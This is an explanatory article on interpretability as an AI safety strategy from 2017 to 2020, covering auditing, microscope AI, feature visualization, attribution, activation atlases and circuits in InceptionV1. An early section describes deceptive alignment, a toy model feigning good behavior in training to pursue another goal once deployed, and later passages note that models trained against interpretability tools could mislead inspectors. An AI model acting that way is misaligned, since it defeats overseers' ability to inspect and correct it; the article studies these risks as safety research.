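# Interpretability as a safety strategy, 2017–2020: auditing neural networks and microscope AI

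## Why researchers proposed looking inside trained networks

Interpretability, or transparency, is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. Between 2017 and 2020, a small group of researchers, most of them around Chris Olah and the online journal *Distill*, argued that this work could make artificial intelligence safer. Their two main proposals were auditing and microscope AI. A network would be audited before release, and its makers would discard it if it had learned the wrong thing. With microscope AI, people would use a network only as a source of knowledge, which they would extract by studying its internals, and would never let it act in the world.

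Both proposals start from the way engineers make neural networks. A programmer writes a procedure that finds the steps the network will follow, rather than writing the steps directly as in ordinary software. The procedure produces these steps as millions of numbers that nobody chose.

### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a calculation in layers. Each layer is a set of neurons (or units), and each neuron outputs one number, its activation, for each input. To get that number the neuron takes the activations $x_i$ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $b$, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

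$$a = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

The designers decide how many layers there are and which neurons connect to which. They do not set the weights. These start out random, and training changes them. A program runs labeled examples through the network, scores the answers with a loss function $L$ (the worse the answers, the higher the loss), and works out for every weight whether a slightly larger value would raise or lower the loss. Then it moves each weight a small step in the direction that helps, with $\eta$ as the step size:

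$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network based on its answers, without specifying how the network should arrive at them.

Most of the early findings concern one network, InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It is an image classifier, which takes in a photograph and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. It was trained on photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection whose 2014 contest supplied about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights, and about 6.8 million weights in total. The version that won the contest averaged the predictions of seven trained copies over many crops of each image. The correct label was missing from its top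 five guesses on 6.67 percent of the images, compared with 10.07 percent for a single copy using one crop.

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can print all its weights and activations. In InceptionV1, for example, a single photograph produces roughly 100,000 activations at mixed4c, a layer partway through the network, with 512 at each position in a 14-by-14 grid. The input pixels and output labels have plain meanings, but the numbers in the hidden layers come with no explanation. In a 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that nobody knows how to directly write a program that classifies images, yet people can train a network to do it. The designers know the network's task, architecture and score, but not the method it uses.

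### What a good score leaves open

A high score does not show which method a network has learned, because many methods can usually earn the same score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of an agent, an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The agent is rewarded for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and in every training maze the door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red clutter, the agent's behavior would depend on which of the two it had learned.

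One form of this failure is *proxy alignment*, in which the system pursues something that matched the intended goal in training but can diverge from it later. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that maximizes the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans well as long as the floor is the easiest place to get dust, but if it comes across a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil instead.

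A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, for instance by comparing possible plans. Its objective may differ from the training objective. *Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, because the model's search happens one level below the training process, which is also a search. Whether a model is a mesa-optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it, and good behavior alone does not show that it is one. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that image classifiers are generally not optimizers either, but they thought more advanced systems might be. They also wrote that the conditions that lead training to produce a mesa-optimizer were poorly understood.

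*Deceptive alignment* is behaving well in training in order to be deployed and pursue a different goal afterwards. In a toy example, a model's goal is to reach corner B of a grid, but its trainers want it to reach corner A. It goes through five rounds, two in training and three in deployment. If it heads for B during training, the trainers change its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its goal and reaches B three times in deployment. This assumes quite a lot about the model, which must have a goal that extends beyond the current round, know that training is selecting it for something else, and expect that selection to end. In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment hypothetical.

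These ideas made inspection attractive to people who worried about AI safety. If two models have given the same answers on every test so far, any difference between them is still only internal, and inspection might reveal it. But a deceptive model would be harder to inspect than a robot that has picked up the wrong proxy, because only the deceptive model would have a reason to hide the problem.

### The people and the papers

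The publications that matter most for this period came out in two and a half years:

- 7 November 2017: Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, showed how to generate images that strongly activate a chosen neuron in InceptionV1, and so get an idea of what the neuron responds to.
- 6 March 2018: Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined such images with attribution, an estimate of how much an input region or an internal feature contributed to the output. Google Brain, the Google research group where Olah then worked, released the visualization software, Lucid, along with it, as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced on Google's open-source blog.
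- 6 March 2019: Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, drew maps of whole layers. This was joint work between Google and OpenAI, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases* already lists Olah as a member of OpenAI's staff.
- 11 June 2019: the paper on learned optimization appeared, with funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI.
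- November 2019: Evan Hubinger, one of that paper's authors, published an account of Olah's views on safety on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post and discuss their work.
- 10 March 2020: Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argued that researchers can read circuits, small groups of features and the weights between them, as algorithms.
- 29 May 2020: Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared plans for advanced AI, including microscope AI and several that rely on inspecting a model.

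Olah led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team. *Zoom In* has six authors from OpenAI: Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. Schubert and Carter had also written the earlier *Distill* articles with him. Careers in machine learning depended on conference papers that beat a benchmark, and Olah founded *Distill* as part of this effort so that researchers could also earn credit for explaining and visualizing what models do.

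The *Distill* group and the alignment researchers were in contact early. The acknowledgments of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* thank Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety. The *Distill* articles report observations of existing networks, while the alignment papers mostly reason about systems that nobody had built yet. The safety case for interpretability needs both, and the observations can easily make the reasoning about future systems seem better supported than it is.

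### Olah's four reasons

The fullest statement of that safety case from these years is Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities. Hubinger wrote it after long conversations with Olah, who had mostly not put these thoughts in writing, and he warns at the top that everything in it is his own interpretation. Olah replied in a comment that he found it pretty accurate. He also asked readers to credit its new ideas to the loose community around *Distill* more than to him. Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the microscope idea, he said, and Cammarata had coined the term. He added that not everyone in that community shared his views on safety. The post is therefore good secondhand evidence of Olah's views in November 2019, but it is not a position paper of the Clarity team,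 and in places Hubinger openly gives his own opinion.

It lists four ways in which interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance:

1. Auditing: inspect a model before deployment and start over if it has learned the wrong thing.
2. Deliberate design: build models from an understanding of why they work.
3. Feedback on process: train a model on how it reaches its answers as well as on the answers.
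4. Microscopes instead of agents: learn from a model's internals and leave the acting to people or to other systems.

Deliberate design would change how the field works the most. Researchers mostly improve models by trying things and keeping whatever raises the benchmark score. InceptionV1 is a fair example, even though it began with a theory. Szegedy and colleagues took their guiding idea from mathematical work on sparse networks, in which most possible connections are absent, but after winning the contest they warned that it was "still questionable" whether this idea explained the network's quality. Olah wanted researchers to be able to settle such questions by looking inside a model to learn why it works. They could then use that knowledge to improve the model and better predict where it will fail.

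Olah also expected a less direct benefit. Not knowing how a model works was completely normal in 2019, and he hoped that partial understanding would make the remaining ignorance look alarming. He compared this to building bridges. People who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood until it holds may not realize what there is to worry about in a bigger one. Once they have watched an engineer analyze the structure, they notice when nobody has done the analysis.

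He imagined a field in which a large share of researchers would catalogue what existing models compute instead of building new ones. He thought neuroscientists and systems biologists could move into this field, since they already know how to study circuits that nobody designed. He also thought the work would suit researchers who could not afford to train the largest models.

An obvious objection is that people who understand why models work will build more powerful ones, and so bring forward the systems that worry safety researchers. Hubinger conceded in his post that this probably happens, and Olah agreed that it is a drawback. Olah argued that the effect depends on whether design based on understanding can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out network designs. If it can, capabilities will advance faster, but the field will also move toward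 systems it understands, and Olah expected that to help alignment more than the acceleration hurt it. If it can't, deliberate design will bring little benefit and little acceleration, and auditing will still be worth doing. In the discussion below the post, he said that principled design was a long way from competing with existing methods, so he expected interpretability to be useful well before it accelerated anything.

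The argument's weak point is its assumption that interpretability research will improve safety as well as speed up AI progress. Researchers might learn enough from a model's internals to make the next one stronger, but not enough to predict what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation. The post describes Olah as willing to bet that the good outweighs the bad, but it gives no measurement of either effect.

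Feedback on process is the only item on the list that Olah and his co-authors had already argued for in print, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Training normally rewards a model for its answers. With good enough tools, people could also reward or penalize how it reached them, much as teachers ask students to show their work. This would help when the answers people review don't reveal a problem. For example, a model may discriminate too subtly for an evaluator to point to anything definite, or it may have a bad habit whose consequences never come up in the training problems. The Clarity team was also working on model diffing, which compares two models in terms of high-level concepts, and Hubinger suggested that overseers could use it to follow how a model changes during training.

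Using an interpretability tool to train a model is technically easy, because nearly all of the group's interpretability methods are differentiable, so gradient descent can run through the tool just as it runs through the network. This is dangerous because training would push the model toward whatever looks right in the tool, and a model can look right by misleading the people who use it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises this problem and adds that such training puts interpretability techniques in an adversarial setting, where the accuracy of the pictures they produce matters a great deal.

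## What inspection found in image classifiers

By March 2019 the *Distill* group had three main tools for inspecting InceptionV1: feature visualization, attribution and activation atlases. With them, the group found several mistaken associations in the network that its test score did not reveal. Other researchers then tested the tools, and some of the results were bad enough to change how one should interpret the images the tools produce.

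### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization works much like training, except that it leaves the weights alone and changes the image. A program starts from random noise $x$ and works out for every pixel whether a slightly higher value would raise the activation $a(x)$ of the chosen neuron. It moves each pixel a small step in the direction that helps, and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

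*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that this procedure looks for a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve by increasing the neuron's activation. A quite different image might activate the neuron more.

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* target a whole channel rather than a single neuron. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same set of detectors at every position in the image, and all the copies of one detector make up a channel. A program can also target a class's logit, the raw score that the network later converts into a probability. Targeting the probability itself gave worse pictures, possibly because the easiest way to raise it is often to lower the other classes' scores.

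The plain version of this procedure doesn't really work, because it fills the image with fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often invisibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. They reduced the noise in two ways. Before every step, the program shifted, scaled and rotated the image by small random amounts (up to 16 pixels, 5 percent and 5 degrees), so only patterns that survived these changes could build up. The program also adjusted the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, instead of pixel by pixel, and scaled the waves so that fine detail did not dominate. Most of the published images took 2,560 steps. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still used the group's method, because naive optimization still tended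 to produce the noise.

These corrections affect what a picture means. Adding a second model that has learned what photographs look like gives the most lifelike pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second model. Without any correction, everything in the picture comes from the network under study, but the picture is unreadable. The *Distill* group used fairly little correction.

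Searching ImageNet for the photographs that activate a neuron most is simpler than optimizing an image from noise, but optimization is meant to separate what causes the response from what merely accompanies the cause. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs' heads, the neuron could be responding to the eyes, the snout or the fur. An optimized image should contain only what raises the activation.

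A single optimized image can still mislead. The image optimized for one neuron in layer mixed4a showed two eyes and some downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron probably responded to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon with a color and texture close to dog fur. In a later layer, the same technique revealed a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they are a serious problem for anyone trying to understand a network one neuron at a time.

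### Tracing a label back through the network

A picture of what a neuron responds to doesn't show whether the network used that response. Attribution gives an estimate. The method in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* multiplies each activation by the rate at which the class score rises when that activation rises. For the activations $h$ at one position and a class $c$, this comes to

$$\text{attribution}_c = h \cdot \nabla_h\,\text{logit}_c = \sum_i h_i\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_c}{\partial h_i}$$

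Suppose a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 4, and the score for "Labrador retriever" rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation. The detector is then credited with 2 points of the score.

The formula treats the rest of the network as linear. This is exact for mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, but it is an approximation for earlier layers and can fail badly there. If the score rises with a neuron's activation and then levels off, the gradient on the level part is zero, so the formula gives the neuron no credit even though the score would fall if its activation dropped to zero. Integrated gradients handles this by adding up the gradient as the activation goes from zero to its actual value, which takes more computation.

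Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors saw no clear right answer among the attribution methods of 2018 and expected better ones to replace theirs. They trusted attribution between neighboring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. In their experience, attribution from high-level features to the output was also much more consistent than attribution to the input pixels. They worked on InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why. A tool that works well on it may therefore do worse on other networks.

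### Mapping a whole layer

Looking at neurons one at a time misses how they work together, and looking at one photograph at a time misses everything that the photograph doesn't contain. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a way to get an overview of a layer:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training images through the network. For each image, record all the activations at one random position, away from the edges. At mixed4c that gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
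2. Lay the lists out as points on a plane with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar lists close together.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average all the lists that fall in each cell.
4. Use feature visualization to draw an image for each average, and label it with the class that those activations support most, according to their average attribution.

To draw a cell with average $v$, the program looks for an image whose activations $h$ maximize

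$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{\,n+1}}{\big(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\big)^{n}}$$

This is the dot product $h \cdot v$ multiplied by the $n$th power of the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $v$. The cosine factor favors images that activate the neurons in the right proportions over images that just activate them strongly.

In the atlas of layer mixed4c, animal heads shade into fur, then into legs and feet, bare ground, sand and finally water. Lettering and people are on the other side. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but people appear in many of its photographs, and the network learned a good deal about them. The cells that show people support labels such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". Carter and colleagues suspected that the uniform skin color of the people in the atlas reflected the training photographs.

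Comparing layers gives some idea of how the network combines features into a label. At mixed4c, sand and water are separate features that both support "sandbar", and by mixed5b a single pattern combines them. For "fireboat", the atlas of mixed4d shows windows, cranes and water as separate features. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and the background of water or buildings helps the network distinguish the two.

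An atlas depends on many choices, though. It shows only combinations of activations that occur in the sample of photographs. Different settings for the layout program can give a different map, and a badly chosen cell size can hide a feature in an average. Carter and colleagues chose their method partly for its looks, which is reasonable for a display. They also tried standard clustering methods, which group the activations more directly, but rejected them because the pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret. They also wrote that researchers could learn little from comparing the atlases of two slightly different models.

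### Noodles, baseballs and air tanks

The atlases were most useful for showing how the network tells two similar classes apart. The group kept only the activations that contribute to one class or the other and plotted them by how much more they support one than the other. Much of what appeared was sensible, such as woks being rounder and deeper than frying pans. But the wok side also had something like noodles, which by themselves strongly support the class "carbonara".

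In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", the shark side had a shape that looked like a baseball. One detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a white ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side had something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported the label "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detector to recognize air tanks.

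The noodles have a different explanation from the baseball and the locomotive. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans, so the network learned a real correlation that has nothing to do with the shape of the pan. In OpenAI's announcement of the article, Olah and Schubert compared this to problems of fairness and bias, where a model also relies on something that correlates with the right answer without causing it. Baseballs don't correlate with sharks, but they affect the classification because one detector responds to two unrelated things and the network uses it for both.

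All three findings began as someone's interpretation of a computer-generated picture, so they needed a test. The group pasted a photograph of a baseball into the corner of a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the network's top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

They then repeated this with sets of ten patches, each set including the original patch, on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the class they wanted to change. The patches flipped the label to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. When they also chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. A patch might work just by covering part of the whale, so they compared every attack with a patch of random noise.

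OpenAI gave higher numbers, with noodles in the corner fooling the network 45 percent of the time and some other patches succeeding as often as 93 percent. The figures are compatible, because 2 in 5 is the rate for all the patches together and OpenAI's rates are for individual ones. The noodles are a fairly typical patch, and some others must do much worse than 40 percent to offset the best ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 93 percent result used a fixed position or the best of the four corners.

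Carter and colleagues tested only one model. They warned that not every comparison of two classes reveals such a patch, and that some of the pictures have no effect when tested. They also thought a more systematic search for patches would probably use another method. Adversarial patches, which a program optimizes to fool a network, work far more reliably than the photographs of noodles and baseballs. The photographs are interesting because people picked them after looking inside the network.

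The experiment is good evidence that inspection can find real flaws that nobody was looking for. Presumably few of ImageNet's whales have a baseball next to them, so a flaw like this would hardly affect the test score. The experiment is much weaker evidence that inspection finds most flaws. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 499,500 pairs to compare, and the article describes three where the network went wrong. Without knowing how many flaws the network had, nobody could say what share the atlases had found. Olah and Schubert took the results as grounds for more optimism that people could interpret vision models "in a strong sense", but a few striking cases in an unusually readable network are only weak support for that.

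### A horse classifier and a game-playing agent

Researchers in Berlin had a similar case, with a better-known moral. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the test set. To see why, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that divides the output $f(x)$ among the input pixels so that the shares $R_p$ add up to it:

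$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

On some photographs of horses, one classifier's relevance was mostly on the horse and rider, while the other's was on a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The tags were copyright marks on pictures from the photo site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organizers and participants of the challenge had overlooked them for years. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs made the second classifier's decision much weaker, and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

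The classifier that relied on the tag used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes the statistics of many small image patches. It was not a deep network, although people often tell this story about neural networks. The deep network relied on the horse, and removing the tag hardly affected it. However, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that VGG16, another well-known deep network, also gave the tag high relevance after training on the same photographs.

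Lapuschkin's deep network also had a flaw. It accepted only square images, so a program padded the edges of the photographs. For airplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an airplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it only with SpRAy, a program that sorts the heatmaps for a whole dataset into groups of similar ones so that a person can check each group. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output.

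Image classifiers only produce labels, and safety researchers worried more about agents. In these years, the *Distill* group came closest to studying such agents in *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The paper examines a small agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, and it received a reward only for the coin. At every step it received a 64-by-64-pixel image, chose an action and estimated its chance of finishing the level.

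The team used integrated gradients to trace that estimate back to a hidden layer, and grouped the layer's channels into a few directions. These corresponded to things in the game, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case a passing enemy had hidden a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, jumped into it. The network also sometimes detected things that weren't there. Its estimate once dropped from 94 to 85 percent for a single step because it mistook the agent's crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

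Hilton's team then checked their reading by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction for buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along $v$. They built this into the weights of the next layer, so that the rest of the network no longer received the buzzsaw signal. In 10,000 levels, failures at buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while failures at enemies stayed about the same. The same edit for enemies moving left raised failures at those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. This goes further than the patch experiments, because the researchers predicted what a change inside the network would do and measured the result.

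But the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.20 percent of levels, far more often than the edited agent hit visible ones. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis had not found. By repeating the edit, the team reached about 50 percent blindness before the agent's other abilities suffered. This is probably the article's most important result for someone who wants to find and remove a dangerous feature.

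Two more results limit how widely the methods apply. Feature visualization by optimization, which works well on InceptionV1, produced only clouds of color beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network. Nothing the team tried made a noticeable difference, so they had to use examples from actual play. The features were also easy to interpret only if the agent had trained on many different levels. After training on 100 levels, agents completed 62 to 64 percent of new levels, and two researchers judged between 4 and 53 percent of the features interpretable. After 100,000 levels, agents completed over 99 percent of new levels, and the researchers judged 70 to 96 percent of the features interpretable, though they could partly guess how many levels each agent had trained on. Hilton and colleagues suggested that interpretable features tend to arise when the training data are diverse enough, but called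 this hypothesis highly unproven.

### How far to trust the heatmaps

In all these cases, somebody looked at a picture and found that it made sense, but a picture can make sense without having much to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two simple tests for this problem in saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the input pixels that supposedly matter for a label.

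"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and redrew the map each time. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely. The second test compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer, passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same after randomization. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without using a trained network.

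The results for integrated gradients and for gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, were less clear. After the randomization, the maps still showed the bird in the photograph and looked convincing, because multiplying by the input keeps the bird's outline whatever the network does. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, were no longer related to the original ones.

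The *Distill* method also multiplies an activation by a gradient, so the finding casts some doubt on it. The finding doesn't directly refute the method, because Adebayo and colleagues tested maps of input pixels, while the *Distill* group mostly traced labels to hidden layers, with a method that Carter and colleagues described as similar to Grad-CAM. The finding applies more closely to the horse study, because one version of LRP is mathematically the same as gradient times input on simple networks without the constant term $b$. The heatmaps alone would therefore be weak evidence, and the case against the horse classifier depends on the experiments that cut and pasted tags.

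*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. When images contain several objects but only one determines the label, Guided Backprop passes a modified version of the randomization test. A method's failure on one task therefore does not show that it fails in general. Disputes about these tests are hard to settle because nobody has a set of correct saliency maps to compare against.

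### How far to trust the visualizations

If feature visualizations explain what a neuron responds to, they should help people predict its response to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a channel and had to say which of two photographs would activate it strongly. Feature visualizations helped, since participants who saw them were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But with ordinary photographs that activate the channel strongly, which the researchers had meant only as a baseline, participants were right 92 percent of the time and answered faster and more confidently. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that the researchers had picked because they looked easy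 to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones.

The experiment made the task easier with both kinds of reference picture, because each question paired a photograph that activated the channel very strongly with one that hardly activated it. The questions were also about photographs, which may have favored photographs as references. The experiment did not test the main argument for optimization, which is that it separates what causes a channel to activate from what merely accompanies the cause.

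Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two versions, each with a square covering a different place. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible, and participants had to say which version still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes should expect covering the eyes to lower its activation. Across more than 12,000 trials, participants were right 60 percent of the time with no reference images, 67 percent with optimized images, and 66 to 67 percent with photographs or mixtures of the two. The optimized images, which should have isolated the cause of the activation, helped a little, but no more than the other reference images did.

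Newer visualization methods do somewhat better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which 174 participants predicted activations better from images made with a method called MACO than from those made with the 2017 method. *VITAL* (2025) introduces another method, which beat MACO in a study with 58 participants. *VITAL* also says that the field still lacks clear measures of what makes a visualization good.

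Choosing between two photographs may be a poor test of whether people understand a unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the images that hardly activate a unit make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant can then rule out the photograph of corn and answer correctly without knowing what the unit does respond to. Borowski's participants also saw weakly activating images, so their scores of 82 and 92 percent may be partly due to this kind of elimination.

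*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest criticism of the method, which is that a network may process optimized images differently from photographs. The team first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading while it still classifies photographs normally. They then examined an unaltered InceptionV1. If an optimized image for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as a photograph of a cat. The team measured this similarity at every layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is that of photographs from different classes. The optimized images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

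Some of this mismatch is harmless, since a drawing of a cat can differ from a photograph in its fine texture and still be a good drawing. But the mismatch extends to the middle layers, where the *Distill* articles describe neurons that respond to parts of objects. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applies the method to a model of brain responses, reports the related difficulty that the optimized images are more extreme than anything in natural data, and the image with the highest activation is not always the most recognizable.

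Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no improvement in drawing the most activating image can fully solve the problem. Let $f$ be a unit's activation as a function of the image, and suppose a user knows the images that give its highest and lowest values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, as well as those values. Without even looking at the images, the user can guess the halfway value for every new image and never be wrong by more than

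$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees anything better. For any unit and any prediction method, there is another possible unit with exactly the same visualizations on which the method's worst error is at least that large. One can infer very little about a function from where it peaks, unless one already knows a lot about the function. The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved. Borowski's participants did predict activations much better than chance.

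Geirhos's team recommends feature visualization for exploring a network but advises against using it to confirm a claim. The best findings of 2019 meet that standard. An odd shape in an atlas suggested the baseball, and the group using the atlas then pasted real baseballs onto real photographs and counted the labels that changed. That count would be valid even if the atlas represented the network poorly. An inspection that finds nothing odd is harder to trust, because it leaves no suspicion to test and the pictures are the only evidence that the network is sound.

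## Translating a network into readable code

An inspection that found no problems would be more reassuring if the inspectors understood what every part of the network does. Olah thought people could reach that point, and according to Hubinger, this was one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety. Olah compared the task to reverse compilation. A compiler turns readable source code into a binary file of machine instructions, and reverse engineers sometimes turn such a file back into readable code. Olah thought researchers could do the same with a trained network. The resulting program might be as large as the Linux kernel, an operating system core with millions of lines of code, but people would be able to read it and it would be faithful to the network.

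*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to a binary's instructions, and its neurons to the registers where a machine keeps intermediate values. Someone who reverse-engineers a binary has to name these values, and a feature visualization can serve as a name for a neuron. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided the job into two steps, correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The neurons have to come first because a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.8 without knowing what the two neurons it connects represent.

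### What "faithful" means

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, asked whether a "faithful" program had to give exactly the same outputs as the network or only capture the important parts. He thought an exact match was impossible, because networks compute with continuous quantities and code like the Linux kernel works in discrete steps. He also didn't see how a looser match would work. He suggested trying the translation on a toy network of about 100 neurons.

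Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team replied after talking to Olah, though he did not claim to represent him. Goh said that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that rounding in computer arithmetic makes perfectly identical outputs nearly impossible. His working definition of a faithful translation was a readable network that could replace the original without affecting final accuracy. Under that definition, researchers could round weights and delete those that make no difference to accuracy, but not substitute a simpler model that only approximates the original. Goh also didn't think numerical code was beyond human understanding, since people already understand numerical algorithms for processing images. He said the team was already trying this on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

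Goh's definition is demanding, but a translation could meet it and still omit a flaw that an auditor wants to find. For example, a translation that left out the shark detector's response to baseballs would probably score the same as InceptionV1 on the test images, so it would pass as a drop-in replacement. For safety purposes, the translation also has to agree with the network on unusual inputs.

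### Features and circuits

Olah and colleagues turned this picture into claims that others could test in *Zoom In*, in March 2020. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space. If $h$ is the list of a layer's activations and $u$ is a direction, the feature's value is

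$$f(h) = u \cdot h = \sum_i u_i h_i$$

A single neuron is the simplest case, with one $u_i$ equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The group mostly worked with single neurons but allowed for other directions where these made more sense.

They also claimed that weights connect features into circuits, which people can understand too. If $W$ holds the weights from one layer to the next, a feature $u$ connects to a feature $v$ in the next layer with strength $v^{\top} W u$. The circuits they studied were often small, with fewer than a dozen features. They further claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but they had only anecdotal evidence for this.

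*Zoom In* calls these claims speculative and compares them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong. Many researchers doubted that meaningful features existed. Some thought that image classifiers respond mostly to texture, or to patterns people can't see, and that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistakes. The group answered that circuits are small enough to test. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

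### Ten neurons that detect curves

The group chose curve detectors as its main test case because they lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and features such as ear detectors, which many people didn't. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers. The ten in layer mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers.

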